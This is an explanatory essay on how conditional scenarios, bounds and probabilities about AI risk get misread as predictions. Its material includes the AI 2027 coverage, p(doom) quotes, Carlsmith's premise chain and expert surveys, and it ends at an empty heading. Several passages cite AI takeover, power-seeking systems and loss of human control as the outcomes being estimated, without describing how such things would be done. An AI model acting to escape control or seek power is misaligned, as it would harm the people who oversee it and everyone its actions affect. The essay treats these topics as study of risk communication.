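# How to State Conditional Scenarios, Bounds and Probabilities about AI Risk without Their Being Read as Predictions

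## What conditional, bounding and probability claims are, and how they are misread

People who write about the risks of artificial intelligence (AI) often describe what would happen under some condition, give a lower or upper limit for a quantity, or assign a probability to an outcome. These statements about the future are not predictions, but readers often take them for confident ones.

Readers can interpret the sentence "AI could escape human control by 2030" in several ways. A cautious reader takes it to mean only that nobody can rule this out. Another takes it to mean there is a serious chance, perhaps one in five, and another that the writer expects it to happen. Some will add a condition, such as that companies keep building AI at their present pace. "By 2030" is also ambiguous, since people use it loosely both for a deadline and for the earliest date at which something might happen.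 If humans are still in control in 2031, the reader who thought the writer expected the event will say that the writer was wrong. The reader who understood a one-in-five chance will have learned a little about the writer's judgment, and the reader who understood only a possibility will have learned almost nothing.

### The kinds of claim

A forecast is a statement of what its author expects to happen, all things considered. A projection is an outcome calculated from stated assumptions, which its author need not expect to hold. Climate scientists rely on the distinction because they run their models on assumed paths of future emissions. The World Bank glossary of climate terms describes projections as conditional on social, economic and technological developments "that may or may not be realized". According to the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change's glossary, *Definition of Terms Used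 Within the DDC Pages*, a projection becomes a forecast once somebody calls it "most likely".

AI forecasters publish both model outputs and their own forecasts, sometimes on the same page. Eli Lifland of the AI Futures Project, a group that forecasts AI progress, helped build a model that calculates when AI will reach various milestones. The group's *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027* (2026) shows that in January 2026 his own median date for a fully automated programmer was about a year and a half later than the model's. His date for artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly AI that outdoes top human experts, was a year and a half earlier than the model's, because the model leaves out the automation of hardware research and of the wider economy. Anyone who quoted the model's dates as Lifland's forecast would have given a date too early for the programmer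 and too late for AGI.

A scenario is a described course of events, offered as one possibility among several. Under the IPCC's glossary definition, it should be coherent, internally consistent and plausible, and it is not a forecast. But the IPCC's *Fourth Assessment Report* (2007) notes that some studies use the word for best-guess forecasts, and *AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025), a month-by-month story of AI outgrowing human control, describes its scenario as both a "best guess" and "one of many possible futures". Readers therefore can't tell from the label "scenario" whether the author expects the events to happen.

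A conditional claim is a statement of what happens, or how probable it is, if some condition holds. An unconditional probability covers every case, including those in which the condition fails. Write A for a catastrophe and C for the condition that no government slows AI development. Then

P(A) = P(A given C) × P(C) + P(A given not-C) × P(not-C).

Suppose a writer puts the chance of catastrophe at 30% if no government intervenes and at 5% if one does, and thinks there is a 60% chance that none will. The unconditional probability is 0.30 × 0.60 + 0.05 × 0.40, or 20%. If the writer publishes only the 30%, readers cannot work out the 20%. If they also learn the 60%, they can only tell that the unconditional probability is between 18% (if catastrophe never follows intervention) and 58% (if it always does).

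Bounds limit a value without estimating it. A lower bound is a claim that the true value is at least a given number, and an upper bound that it is at most a given number. Many bounds in this field are soft, meaning that they probably hold but could be wrong. In *"Biological anchors" is about bounding, not pinpointing, AI timelines*, for example, Holden Karnofsky (2021) defended a report in which Ajeya Cotra estimated when enough computing power to train "transformative" AI would become affordable. He conceded that her method leaves out factors that are almost certain to matter, so nobody should use it to pick the most likely year, but he thought it could still limit what a reasonable person might believe. He put the probability of transformative AI by 2036 at "at least 10%", said he could sympathise with someone who put it at 40–50%, and had trouble seeing the case for anything under 10%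 or over 50%.

The weakest claim in common use is that something "cannot be ruled out". Strictly, this means only that its probability is above zero, or that present evidence does not exclude it, so the phrase fits an event with one chance in a million as well as one with nine chances in ten. *Dimensions of uncertainty communication* (Teigen, 2022), a review of research on how people read such statements, lists the phrase among those too indeterminate to be useful.

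### Median, mode and confidence interval

Dates also cause trouble, because writers who are unsure of a date usually print one year instead of the spread of probabilities they have in mind. The table shows an invented spread for the year an AI milestone arrives.

| Year of arrival | Probability | Probability of arrival by the end of the period |
|---|---|---|
| 2027 | 10% | 10% |
| 2028 | 16% | 26% |
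| 2029 | 13% | 39% |
| 2030 | 10% | 49% |
| 2031 | 8% | 57% |
| 2032 | 7% | 64% |
| 2033–2035 | 15% | 79% |
| 2036–2045 | 11% | 90% |
| After 2045, or never | 10% | – |

The mode is the single most probable year, here 2028. Even so, there is an 84% chance that the milestone arrives in another year or not at all, and a 74% chance that it has not arrived by the end of 2028. The median, the date by which the milestone has a 50% chance of having arrived, falls in early 2031. The mode comes before the median because the probabilities are concentrated in the near years and then decline over decades. Most published distributions of AI dates are skewed this way because a milestone can arrive decades late but cannot arrive before today.

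A range can supplement the single year. In the table, 80% of the probability falls in the years from 2028 to 2045, with 10% on either side. Forecasters often call this an 80% confidence interval, but statisticians use the term more narrowly, for a range around an estimate that shows its statistical uncertainty, usually at the 95% level. If the table averaged the answers of a few hundred forecasters, a statistician might report a median of 2031 with a 95% confidence interval of 2030 to 2032. That interval shows how much the median might have changed with a different sample of forecasters. The chance that the milestone arrives in those three years is 25% according to the table, not 95%.

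### Six ways to misread them

Most of the errors that readers make with these claims fall under one of six descriptions:

- The reader drops the condition, so that "a 30% chance of catastrophe if no government steps in" becomes "a 30% chance of catastrophe".
- The reader takes a bound for the best estimate, and "at least 10%" becomes "about 10%".
- The reader takes a possibility for an expectation, and "could happen by 2030" becomes "will probably happen by 2030".
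- The reader takes an illustration for the predicted route, and believes that the author of a scenario expects each event in it.
- The reader takes a mode for a median, and hears even odds by 2028 where the table gives 26%.
- The reader takes a probability for a yes or no, and counts a forecaster who said 20% as wrong if the event happens.

All but the last have appeared in recent writing about AI, and not only by outsiders. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (November 2026), Lifland, Halstead and colleagues wrote that AI able to replace the best human AI researchers would "likely" arrive in 2027, "assuming no substantial deliberate slowdown". In their full title, "Looks Like the Intelligence Explosion Will Happen in 2027 After All", they kept some of the doubt with "Looks Like" but dropped the condition.

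Later that month, Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, wrote in *Perplexity and Intelligence* (2026) that "we could conceivably see" an avalanche of fundamental advances "as soon as 2027". The headline of the Free Press Journal's report, Kanchwala's *OpenAI Calls For Common AI Safety Limits* (2026), ends "Warns Of Major Breakthroughs By 2027". This presents a conceivable event as an expected one and the earliest date as the latest, although the article itself keeps "could" and "as soon as".

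*AI 2027* was misread in several ways. The magazine Inc. ran the headline "AI Expert Predicted AI Would End Humanity in 2027", although the scenario has two endings and one of them is hopeful. In the AXRP podcast interview *Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (2026), the interviewer suggested that the scenario's broad trajectory was meant to be reasonable, while many of its very concrete details were individually unlikely, as they would be in any specific account of the future. Lifland, who co-wrote the scenario, called that "pretty right".

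Several newspapers, including the Guardian and the Washington Post, also compared the authors' old mode with new figures of a different kind. The AI Futures Project says 2027 had been the authors' modal year for AGI. Daniel Kokotajlo, the scenario's lead author, had a median of 2028 when it came out in April 2025. By January 2026, his median was December 2030. Taking each bare year as its midpoint, as the Project's own graph does, his median moved by about two and a half years, but the delay looks like three and a half years if it is measured from the mode.

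It is harder to say who is to blame when a bound is mistaken for an estimate. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a long-standing writer on AI risk, attacked Cotra's report at length, and Karnofsky answered in *Reply to Eliezer on Biological Anchors* that most of the attack does not apply to the "bounding-based" reading. Karnofsky may be right about what the report supports, but he had needed a separate essay to explain that reading, which suggests that it was not the obvious one.

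### Why many misreadings are reasonable

The philosophy of language offers a more charitable explanation for these misreadings than haste or a weak grasp of probability. In *Logic and Conversation*, Grice (1975) assumes that people who talk to each other are cooperating, and derives several maxims that hearers expect speakers to follow. Under his maxim of quantity, speakers should be as informative as the purposes of the exchange require and, by a second rule that Grice had doubts about, no more informative than that. Under his maxim of quality, they should not say what they believe is false or lack adequate evidence for.

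Hearers use these expectations to work out things the speaker never said. In Grice's example, A is planning a holiday in France, would like to visit a friend, and asks B where the friend lives. B replies, "Somewhere in the South of France." The answer is less informative than A needs, but A has no reason to think that B is being unhelpful. A therefore concludes that B can't say more without going beyond the evidence, and so doesn't know which town the friend lives in. Grice called such a conclusion an implicature.

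A reader who sees "at least 10% by 2036" wants to know how probable the event is. The reader assumes that a cooperative writer who believed in 30% would have said 30%, and so settles on something near 10%. That is an ordinary and sensible quantity inference. But the South of France reasoning is just as available, since the writer may have grounds for a lower bound and none for anything more precise. Grice thought that when several explanations would each make sense of a speaker's choice of words, the implicature is indeterminate among them. The reader therefore has to guess which explanation is right.

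The same reasoning explains most of the other errors. A writer may spend ten pages on what follows if no government steps in, without mentioning that they think governments probably will. Readers expect to be told something that relevant, so they infer that governments probably won't. Grice observed that hearers may wrongly suppose that extra information has a particular point, and a scenario with specific months and budgets encourages readers to suppose this. Bare possibilities resemble another of his examples, in which someone says of a friend with a new job at a bank that he hasn't been to prison yet. This is true of nearly every bank employee, so the hearer looks for a reason for saying it. A reader who assumes that writers don't list remote possibilities at random likewise looks for a reason behind "AI could kill everyone."

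Grice's account is less helpful for explaining why a reader turns 20% into "no", because the writer has stated the full probability and the reader ignores part of it.

An implicature can be false even when the sentence that carries it is true, so a writer can be accurate in every line and still mislead. The writer can cancel an implicature by adding a clause. Karnofsky did this when he followed "at least 10%" with the higher figures that he would also find reasonable, which made clear that he did not mean about 10%.

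### Careless readers or careless writers

One view is that readers are responsible for these misreadings, because the qualification was on the page and a journalist who reports on a forecast has a duty to read it. The AI Futures Project leans this way when it lists the newspapers' "substantial errors" and points out that *AI 2027* stressed its uncertainty several times. A fair argument for this view is that no writer can foresee every inference, and a text that ruled them all out would be unreadable.

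The opposing view is that writers share the blame for misreadings they could have foreseen and easily prevented. Grice's analysis supports this view, since it makes many misreadings predictable from the wording alone. The Project's own account supports it too. The Project calls the comparison of mode with median "wrong, but tricky", because the authors had not reported their old medians or their new mode very prominently, and adds that people other than the journalists also had trouble following the changes. When different kinds of readers have the same trouble, carelessness is a poor explanation. The authors have since added a note to *AI 2027* that gives 2027 as the modal year and the medians as somewhat later, and they have changed the forecast their website shows by default.

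Neither view fits every case. Pachocki put "conceivably" and "as soon as" in the same sentence as the date, and he probably could not have done more in that sentence to keep a headline writer from presenting it as a prediction. *AI 2027*, by contrast, has a year in its title and gives its medians where few readers would find them.

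## Writing the whole claim down before wording it

Readers fill gaps with guesses, so a writer needs to know where the gaps are before choosing any words. A private note setting out the whole claim is enough. The writer can then see what readers would lose with each omission, and an editor who doubts a sentence can ask to see the note. The table lists what the note should contain, using an invented claim as an example.

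| Entry | Question to settle | Invented example |
|---|---|---|
| Event | What exactly would have to happen? | Loss of control: AI systems pursue aims that their developers reject, and nobody can stop them |
| Date | By when? | The end of 2040 |
| Condition | What does the claim assume? | AI systems do most AI research by the end of 2030 |
| Probability given the condition | How likely is the event if the assumption holds, and if it fails? | 20% if it holds, 4% if it fails |
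| Probability of the condition | How likely is the assumption itself? | 50% |
| Type of number | Did a model calculate it, or is it somebody's overall judgement? | Overall judgement |
| Owner | Whose view is it? | The writer's own, not her employer's |

If a claim has no condition, the writer should put "none" in the note to mark the probability as unconditional, since a blank may only mean that the writer hasn't thought about it. People who commission forecasts can also set the condition themselves. METR (2025), an organisation that evaluates AI systems, worked with the Forecasting Research Institute to survey eight AI forecasting experts and ten "superforecasters", people with strong forecasting records. The survey asked for predictions conditional on several hypothetical developments, so everyone was forecasting under the same conditions.

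The type of number needs its own entry because a model's output and its builder's judgement can differ by more than a year, as they did for Lifland. The owner needs one because readers easily mistake an employee's opinion for the employer's position.

### One set of beliefs, three true numbers

Let A be the condition in the table, that AI research is mostly automated by 2030, and B a loss of control by 2040. The writer believes that P(A) = 0.5, P(B given A) = 0.20 and P(B given not-A) = 0.04. Her unconditional probability of B is therefore

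P(B) = 0.5 × 0.20 + 0.5 × 0.04 = 0.10 + 0.02 = 0.12.

Now suppose that she has studied only the fast case and has no opinion about P(B given not-A). The first term is still 0.10 and the second could be anything from 0 to 0.5, so she knows only that P(B) lies between 0.10 and 0.60. If she also makes the modest judgement that a loss of control is no more likely without automated research than with it, P(B given not-A) can't exceed 0.20, so P(B) lies between 0.10 and 0.20.

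So "20%", "12%" and "at least 10%" are all true statements of what she believes, and each invites its own misquotation:

- "20%" is the probability of B if A happens. Somebody who drops the condition will report a 20% chance of losing control of AI by 2040, which is two-thirds higher than her actual figure.
- "12%" already includes the chance that A doesn't happen. Somebody who attaches it to the condition will report that automating AI research carries a 12% risk, when she thinks the risk in that case is 20%. Somebody who borrows the wrong date will report 12% by 2030.
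- "At least 10%" follows from P(A) and P(B given A) alone. Shortened to "10%", it becomes an estimate of P(B) that she doesn't hold. (It does happen to be her probability that A and B both occur.)

A reader who sees two of these numbers in different articles may also conclude that she has changed her mind, and the same can happen once the condition is settled. Leaving aside anything else she has learned, her 12% should become 20% at the end of 2030 if AI systems are doing most AI research by then, and 4% if they aren't. Either change would follow from what she already believed, but it would look like a change of mind to anyone who had seen only the 12%.

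If she has room for two sentences, she can publish nearly the whole note: "I think there is a 12% chance that people lose control of AI by the end of 2040. I would say 20% if AI systems are doing most AI research by the end of 2030, which I think is as likely as not, and 4% if they aren't." She still has to define "lose control" somewhere.

### What p(doom) leaves out

People who work on AI often compress all of this into one number, p(doom), an informal name for someone's probability that AI causes a catastrophe. According to Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all* (2026), some people mean literal extinction, while others include the collapse of civilisation or humanity's loss of control over society. Axios nonetheless listed several people's figures together, none with a date or a condition. They included about 20% from Elon Musk and 10–25% for "a catastrophic outcome" from Dario Amodei,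 the head of the AI company Anthropic.

One such list, in Astral Codex Ten's 2023 post *Why I Am Not (As Much Of) A Doomer (As Some People)*, ran from 2% for the computer scientist Scott Aaronson to over 90% for Yudkowsky. It included 50% from Karnofsky, openly labelled as "on a somewhat related question". Readers can't tell how much of the spread in a list like this comes from disagreement and how much from people answering different questions.

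In September 2026 Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, wrote on X that AI "could kill all humans" and added, "I personally think it is >10% within the next decade." His post has an event, a period, a lower bound and an owner. It has no condition, and it doesn't explain where the number comes from. Within about a week, journalists and commentators had altered almost every entry:

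- Maxwell (2026), in *Anthropic Researcher Says There’s 10% Chance of AI Killing ‘All Humans’*, dropped "more than" from the headline. Her opening sentence added a condition, "without proper safeguards", that was not in the post.
- The headline of CBS News' *Anthropic researcher says more than 10% chance AI "could kill all humans"* (2026) kept the bound and lost the ten years.
- KPRC AM 950's *Anthropic Researcher Warns AI Could 'Kill All Humans' Soon* (2026) had one vague word in its headline where the post had a number and a period.
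- McGreevy (2026), in *Anthropic researcher says AI has over 10% chance to 'kill all humans'*, kept both in the headline, but the article's page title began "Senior Anthropic official admits", which makes a personal opinion sound like a company secret.
- Shendruk (2026), in *Stop trusting the extinction math*, quoted the post correctly and then restated it as a chance that AI destroys us "by 2030", cutting the decade to about four years.

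Tom's Hardware's *More than 10% chance AI 'could kill all humans'* gives the bound, the ten years and the speaker in its headline. Maxwell's added condition matters because, if Hubinger's figure already allowed for the safeguards that people will probably build, his figure for a world without them would be higher than the one she printed. Hubinger had not stated a condition, so she could add one without contradicting him.

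Shendruk's main complaint, however, was that p(doom) sounds scientific but has no data behind it. Gold (2026), in *Please stop quantifying your AI existential risk vibes*, argued that most non-technical people who hear "10%" from Anthropic's alignment lead will assume it is an expert estimate, although nobody has observed an extinction caused by AI and no field has a record of predicting one. Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks who has himself given 10–20%, told CNN that people who offer such numbers are "just giving you their gut feeling". Writers can meet part of this objection by labelling the number as a personal judgement. Hubinger's "I personally think" was such a label, but it is weak when a job title appears next to it.

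### Separate outcomes and chains of premises

In 2023 the alignment researcher Paul Christiano answered the question "what's the probability of a really bad outcome from AI?" with several numbers. He gave a 22% chance of an AI takeover, a 20% chance that most humans die within ten years of the creation of powerful AI (AI that makes human labour obsolete), and a 46% chance that humanity will have irreversibly messed up its future within those ten years.

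These outcomes overlap. Takeover accounts for 11 of the 20 percentage points for mass death, and the other 9 come from causes such as more destructive wars. The 46% combines the 22% for takeover, the 9% for mass death without takeover, and 15% for other failures, such as a permanent dystopia. Christiano's "p(doom)" could therefore be 20%, 22% or 46%. Insiders were confused too. One commenter on his post, whose own figure was 80–90%, had thought Christiano's was closer to 20% than to 50%, and was surprised by how much less they disagreed.

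Christiano also explained that his figures were best guesses and did not come from a calibrated model. He told readers to treat them as having "0.5 significant figures", since he might say 33% one day and 66% another. The figures took into account the efforts people will make to prevent a bad outcome. When commenters asked about a world without such efforts, he put the chance of a takeover by systems that humans build at around 50%, compared with 15% overall, but said that nobody had defined "no effort", which he considered a serious problem.

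In the discussion that followed, a commenter put the chance of disaster at 95% or more if governance was "non-existent or mostly ineffective". This seemed far from Christiano's 50%, but the commenter then explained that the condition meant that whatever people tried turned out to be insufficient, not that nobody tried. If "insufficient" means that the measures failed to prevent the disaster, the wording alone almost guarantees a figure close to 100%. A condition is usable if an observer could check it without first knowing whether the disaster had happened.

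Joseph Carlsmith, then an analyst at the funder Open Philanthropy, chose a different method in a 2021 report on AI that seeks power. He split an existential catastrophe by 2070 into six premises and gave each a probability on the assumption that the earlier ones were true:

1. It becomes possible and affordable to build AI that plans and acts with advanced abilities (65%).
2. People have strong incentives to build it (80%).
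3. Safe versions are much harder to build than versions that seek power in unintended ways but still look attractive to deploy (40%).
4. Some deployed systems seek power in ways that do enormous damage (65%).
5. The problem grows until humanity has permanently lost power (40%).
6. That outcome is an existential catastrophe (95%).

The product is 0.65 × 0.80 × 0.40 × 0.65 × 0.40 × 0.95, or about 5%. Because Carlsmith published every step, readers can work out the figure for any starting point. If the first premise holds, the probability of catastrophe is about 8%. If the first three hold, it is about 25%. All three figures follow from the same beliefs, so a writer who quotes one has to say which premises are assumed. About a year later, Carlsmith raised his overall figure to more than 10%. Citing 5% as his current view is therefore out of date, and dropping "more than" from the new figure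 turns a lower bound into an estimate.

Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, who put the probability above 77%, objected to this kind of chain. He argued that the case for survival should have many steps, because many things have to go right. Lifland similarly complained that the framing may bias both Carlsmith and his reviewers towards low estimates. Both objections concern how people arrive at the number, and the published chain is still clear. A writer who uses one could also list what has to go right, estimate the probability of survival from that list, and check whether the two results agree.

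### How expert surveys turn into slogans

Survey results can be misstated in one more way, because each respondent makes a separate claim. The best-known figures come from the research group AI Impacts, which surveyed AI researchers in 2016, 2022 and 2023. Grace, Stewart and colleagues (2024) reported on the 2023 round in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*. They wrote to everyone they could reach who had published at six leading AI venues in 2022, offered $50, and received 2,778 responses from 18,459 working addresses, a response rate of 15%.

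Each respondent saw one of three questions about extinction, chosen at random, and nearly all also answered a more general question. In the table, "extinction" is short for "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species".

| Question in 2023 | Answers | Median | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| Future AI advances cause extinction | 1,321 | 5% | 16.2% |
| Human inability to control advanced AI causes extinction | 661 | 10% | 19.4% |
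| Future AI advances cause extinction within 100 years | 655 | 5% | 14.4% |
| The long-run effect is "extremely bad (e.g. human extinction)", assuming AI that outdoes humans at every task | 2,704 | 5% | 9% |

The median is the middle researcher's answer, and the means are higher because a minority gave very large probabilities. The wording of the questions also affected the answers. The median probability of extinction through a loss of control was twice the median for extinction from AI advances by any route, although the first is one case of the second and so can't be more probable.

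Journalists made several errors with these numbers. Gizmodo's *Researchers Say There's a 5% Chance That AI Will Cause Human Extinction* presented the median of a very wide range of answers as a shared opinion, and its first sentence attached the 5% to AI that becomes "uncontrollable", the one wording with a median of 10%. IFLScience reported the 5% median as the mean. After the 2022 survey, AI Impacts' *How bad a future do ML researchers expect?* had already warned against reading "median 5%" to mean that 5% of researchers expect extremely bad outcomes. That would be much less alarming than the actual result.

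Across the four questions, the share of respondents who gave at least 10% ranged from 38% to 51%. The 51% must be for the question about control, because the other three each had a median of 5%, which rules out a majority at 10% or more. The most popular version of the result, that half of AI researchers see a 10% chance of human extinction, is therefore close to the truth for that question only. The 51% represents about 340 people. In 2022, the same question also had a median of 10%, but only 162 people answered it.

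The slogan also shortens "at least 10%" to "10%" and drops "similarly permanent and severe disempowerment". An accurate version would be: "In a 2023 survey of researchers who publish at leading AI venues, between 38% and 51% of respondents, depending on the question, gave at least a 10% chance to human extinction or a similarly bad outcome from advanced AI."

Grace and colleagues misstated their own survey result in one passage, writing that up to 51.4% of respondents estimated "a greater than 10% chance". They wrote "at least" in the abstract and "10% or higher" in a chart caption. The difference is large when many people answer in round numbers. "Greater than" must be wrong, because if 51.4% had answered above 10%, the median would also have been above 10%. IFLScience copied the faulty sentence.

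### Criticism and defence of the AI Impacts surveys

Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* reported doubts about who was in the sample. Margaret Mitchell, chief ethics scientist at the AI company Hugging Face, noted that the survey left out the conferences on AI and ethics. Others suspect that people who worry about extinction are more willing to fill in a survey on AI's future.

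Katja Grace, who leads the surveys, replied in AI Impacts' *FAQ* that the invitation didn't mention risk, that 95% of those who began the 2023 survey finished it, and that 15% is a normal response rate for a mailing of this size. Her best evidence is that the median was also 5% among respondents who had given little or no thought to the effects of smarter-than-human machines, so worried enthusiasts cannot explain that figure. This answers the most common suspicion well, though it doesn't exclude every bias, since some researchers may stay away because they dislike such surveys.

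The precision of the numbers is harder to defend. When Grace and colleagues asked for the date by which AI would have a 50% chance of outdoing humans at every task, the answer was 17 years away, but it was 34 years away when they named the dates and asked for the probabilities. A 2023 study by the Forecasting Research Institute found a far larger effect among members of the public. According to *A major flaw in the Forecasting Research Institute's "Longitudinal Expert AI Panel" survey* (2025), a critique published on an online forum, the median chance of human extinction by 2100 was 5% when respondents gave a percentage. It was about one in 15 million, or 750,000 times smaller, when they gave odds of "1 in X" and were shown the odds of some rare events for comparison.

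Grace doubts that AI researchers who answer 5% mean a tiny probability, because someone who wanted a very small whole number would enter 0 or 1. She concedes that experts' predictions are inconsistent and unreliable, and that nobody knows how much of the probability is for literal extinction. Some respondents wrote in other disasters, and she sees some evidence that extinction's share is low. The surveys are therefore good evidence that concern is widespread among AI researchers, but not that extinction has any particular probability.

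### Newer surveys

AI Impacts ran its survey again in 2024, but Grace's FAQ, written in late 2025, still describes the results as coming soon. Other newer surveys differ in their questions and participants. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, reported that three-quarters of the participants in a forecasting survey gave more than a 10% chance of "extremely bad" outcomes from human-level AI. It described them, with some simplification, as junior AI professionals whose views are common in the AI safety community. Another survey, *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025), found that the AI experts who knew least about AI safety were the least concerned, so the result of any survey will depend on how much its participants know about AI safety.

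The event being forecast can change between the question and the report, as it did with the Forecasting Research Institute's expert panel. The Institute announced that the average expert saw a 23% chance of "rapid" AI progress by 2030. *A major flaw in the Forecasting Research Institute's "Longitudinal Expert AI Panel" survey* points out that the experts had been asked what percentage of the panel would, at the end of 2030, choose "rapid" as the best description of events. An expert certain that progress will be moderate might still expect a quarter of their colleagues to call it rapid.

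The condition was the problem in an audience survey at Harvard University in March 2026. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (Kestin and Soares, 2026) reports the survey, which was held at Soares's talk about his book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. The survey used the first AI Impacts question about extinction, with an added instruction to assume that AI companies "proceed largely unimpeded by external intervention". Of roughly 180 people in the audience, 89 answered both before and after the event. They chose from seven ranges, and the median answer moved from 40–60% to 60–80%.

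The abstract mentions unimpeded development in its first sentence, but the second gives the median estimate of existential risk from advanced AI as 70% without that condition. Respondents could choose only ranges, and 70% is the midpoint of one. The gap between this figure and the 5% from AI Impacts looks like an enormous difference of opinion. Kestin and Soares acknowledge that some of the gap may come from the added assumption, the self-selected audience, the ranges and the two years between the surveys. The assumption alone could matter a great deal. Somebody who put the risk at 70% if companies were unimpeded and 10% if governments intervened, and who thought governments were as likely as not to intervene, would have an unconditional probability of 40%.

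## Choosing between words and numbers

Once the claim is written out in full, the writer has to decide whether to state its probability as a word, a number, or both. Most people choose a word. In 1951, American intelligence analysts discovered that such a word may convey little, even to the people who chose it.

In March of that year they issued an estimate concluding that an attack on Yugoslavia "should be considered a serious possibility". A few days later, the chairman of the State Department's Policy Planning Staff asked Sherman Kent, a member of the board that had agreed the wording, what odds the phrase meant. Kent said about 65 to 35 in favour of an attack. This jolted the chairman, who had taken it to mean much lower odds. Kent then asked the other board members, and their odds of an attack ranged from 20–80 to 80–20, though they had all approved the sentence.

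Kent (1964), in *Words of Estimative Probability*, told this story and offered a remedy. He and a colleague had first tried to attach odds to eleven phrases. They found the distinctions too fine for their evidence and settled on five:

| Phrase | Probability |
|---|---|
| Almost certain | 93%, give or take about 6 points |
| Probable | 75%, give or take about 12 |
| Chances about even | 50%, give or take about 10 |
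| Probably not | 30%, give or take about 10 |
| Almost certainly not | 7%, give or take about 5 |

Kent reserved "possible" for events whose odds nobody could estimate, and he banned adjectives such as "serious" before it. He also noticed that writers combine hedges. If "we believe" and "likely" each mean 75%, then "we believe it likely" means 0.75 × 0.75, or about 56%, which writers almost never intend.

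Some of Kent's colleagues, whom he called the "poets", thought that putting numbers on judgments gave language a bogus precision. Their best point was that many readers will take only a general impression from a carefully chosen word. Kent admitted this and said he deplored it. The CIA's later introduction to his essay concedes that his efforts to quantify such judgments "did not prevail".

### What the words mean to readers

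Researchers have since run many "translation studies", in which people say what percentage they take a phrase to mean. Wark's *The Definition of Some Estimative Expressions*, a companion to Kent's essay, reported an early one with 240 intelligence analysts and 63 policy officers. Wark counted a phrase as having an agreed meaning if at least 70% of the answers fell within ten percentage points of the most common answer. The table gives the analysts' answers for some of the phrases.

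| Phrase | Most common answer | Analysts within ten points of it |
|---|---|---|
| Almost certainly | 90% | 99% |
| Probably | 75% | 90% |
| Likely | 70% | 83% |
| Good chance | 70% | 81% |
| Unlikely | 20% | 80% |
| Possibly | 50% | 53% |
| Serious possibility | 60% | 49% |

Some words have a rough shared meaning, at least among colleagues, but Kent's "serious possibility" was among the least consistently understood on the list. Most answers for it fell between 25% and 95%. The policy officers, who read the reports, consistently gave lower figures than the analysts who wrote them. Respondents also disagreed about vague dates. For "next few years", 19% chose two to three years, 30% two to four, and 34% two to five. A writer who expects AI to change something "in the next few years" should name the year.

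Later studies have found much the same pattern. According to Teigen's review, groups agree fairly well on average about what probability words mean, but individuals differ more than most people realise. In one study, interpretations of "not certain" ranged from 5% to 70%. Specialist usage can also differ greatly from ordinary usage. One health authority recommended calling any medical risk above 1% "high", but students and even doctors took "high risk" to mean about 40–50%. Calling a 5% chance of catastrophe a "high risk", because 5% is alarmingly high for a catastrophe, invites the same misunderstanding.

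*Do claims about certainty make estimates less certain?* (Teigen and Juanchich, 2024) reports nine studies with 2,784 people, in which participants often trusted a statement less when it began with "I am certain" or "it is certain" than when it was made plainly. People don't usually vouch for something that nobody doubts, so the assurance suggests that somebody does. It can also reveal that the speaker is relying on judgement rather than a measurement.

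People who state a probability tend to prefer words, while people who receive one tend to prefer numbers, a pattern psychologists call the communication preference paradox. But listeners care less about getting a number when nobody knows the probability precisely. *Do people really prefer verbal probabilities?* reports that participants used words more for gaps in their own knowledge and numbers more for known distributions, but that the difference shrank greatly when the two kinds of uncertainty were equally precise. Kent suspected that writers also choose some phrases because they sound definite while sparing the writer responsibility for the estimate.

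### Phrases that point one way

A 30% chance that something happens is also a 70% chance that it doesn't, but most phrases used to express probability draw attention to only one of these possibilities. This is called directionality, and it affects people's decisions.

Two phrases that convey about the same probability can lead people to different decisions. In a 1999 experiment by Karl Halvor Teigen and Wibecke Brun, participants read about Marianne, a patient considering a new and controversial treatment for migraine. When told there was "some possibility" that it would help, nearly all said they would advise her to try it. When told this was "quite uncertain", only a third recommended it, although people take both phrases to mean a probability of about 30–35%. A third group received only a number, and 58% of them recommended the treatment.

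Asking people to explain a phrase shows whether it points towards an event happening or not happening. When told that a tennis player "has a chance" of winning, people explain that she is strong and skilful, but when told that her victory is "uncertain", they mention her opponent's skill. "A slight possibility" points towards the event even though it means a low probability, while "not quite certain" points away from it even though it means a high one. The choice of phrase can also suggest whether a probability has risen or fallen. Speakers tend to call a 60% probability "probable" if it has risen from 30% and "not certain" if it has fallen from 90%.

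A writer could describe a one-in-three chance that AI developers keep control of their systems as "some possibility" or as "quite uncertain". The first phrase would encourage readers to let the developers carry on, and the second would encourage them to intervene, even if the writer meant to recommend neither. Collins and Mandel (2019), in *Cultivating credibility with probability words and numbers*, found that words convey an implicit recommendation more clearly than a probability, and that numbers do the reverse. A writer who wants to give advice can put it in a separate sentence, where readers can see it and disagree with it.

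Numbers aren't perfectly neutral either. "A 30% chance of disaster" mentions only the disaster, so readers have to work out the 70% chance of avoiding it themselves. When participants completed sentences of the form "there is a 30% chance of success, because …", they gave reasons for success about half the time. For unwelcome outcomes, they mostly gave reasons why the outcome would happen, even at lower percentages. The simplest correction is to print both figures.

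### Why a "likely" date may be improbable

Published likelihood scales, including the IPCC's, reserve "likely" for probabilities well above 50%. That works for yes-or-no events but not for quantities or dates, because people then use "likely" to describe the middle of the distribution, even if the middle contains little probability.

*What is a "likely" amount?* (Teigen, Juanchich and Løhre, 2022) demonstrated this in six studies with 2,228 people. In one, participants saw a bar chart of the possible costs of a road project, with a percentage above each bar, and completed the sentence "Likely costs will be between … million and … million." Forty-three of them chose only the tallest bar, £101–110 million, which was labelled 16%. When asked how probable those costs were, ten of the 43 answered 15% or 16%, in line with the chart, but most gave more than 50%.

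In everyday English, a "likely" cost can be one with a high probability, or one that is typical and worth preparing for. Grice's maxim of quantity, that speakers should give as much information as the conversation requires, favours the second use. An estimate that a road will cost "between nothing and £200 million" would almost certainly be correct, but it wouldn't help anyone plan the road.

This mistake is easy to make with AI timelines. In the invented spread of arrival dates given earlier, 2028 had a probability of only 16%, but a writer might still call it "the likely year". The writer can avoid this by giving the probability of a yes-or-no event, such as "a 26% chance by the end of 2028".

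In the same research, participants saw how long a set of batteries had lasted, from 1.5 to 3.5 hours, and had to name a duration that was "unlikely". They favoured four hours, longer than any battery had lasted. People may place "unlikely" at about 20% on a scale, but when asked for an example, they tend to pick something that never happens.

### When the outcome is severe

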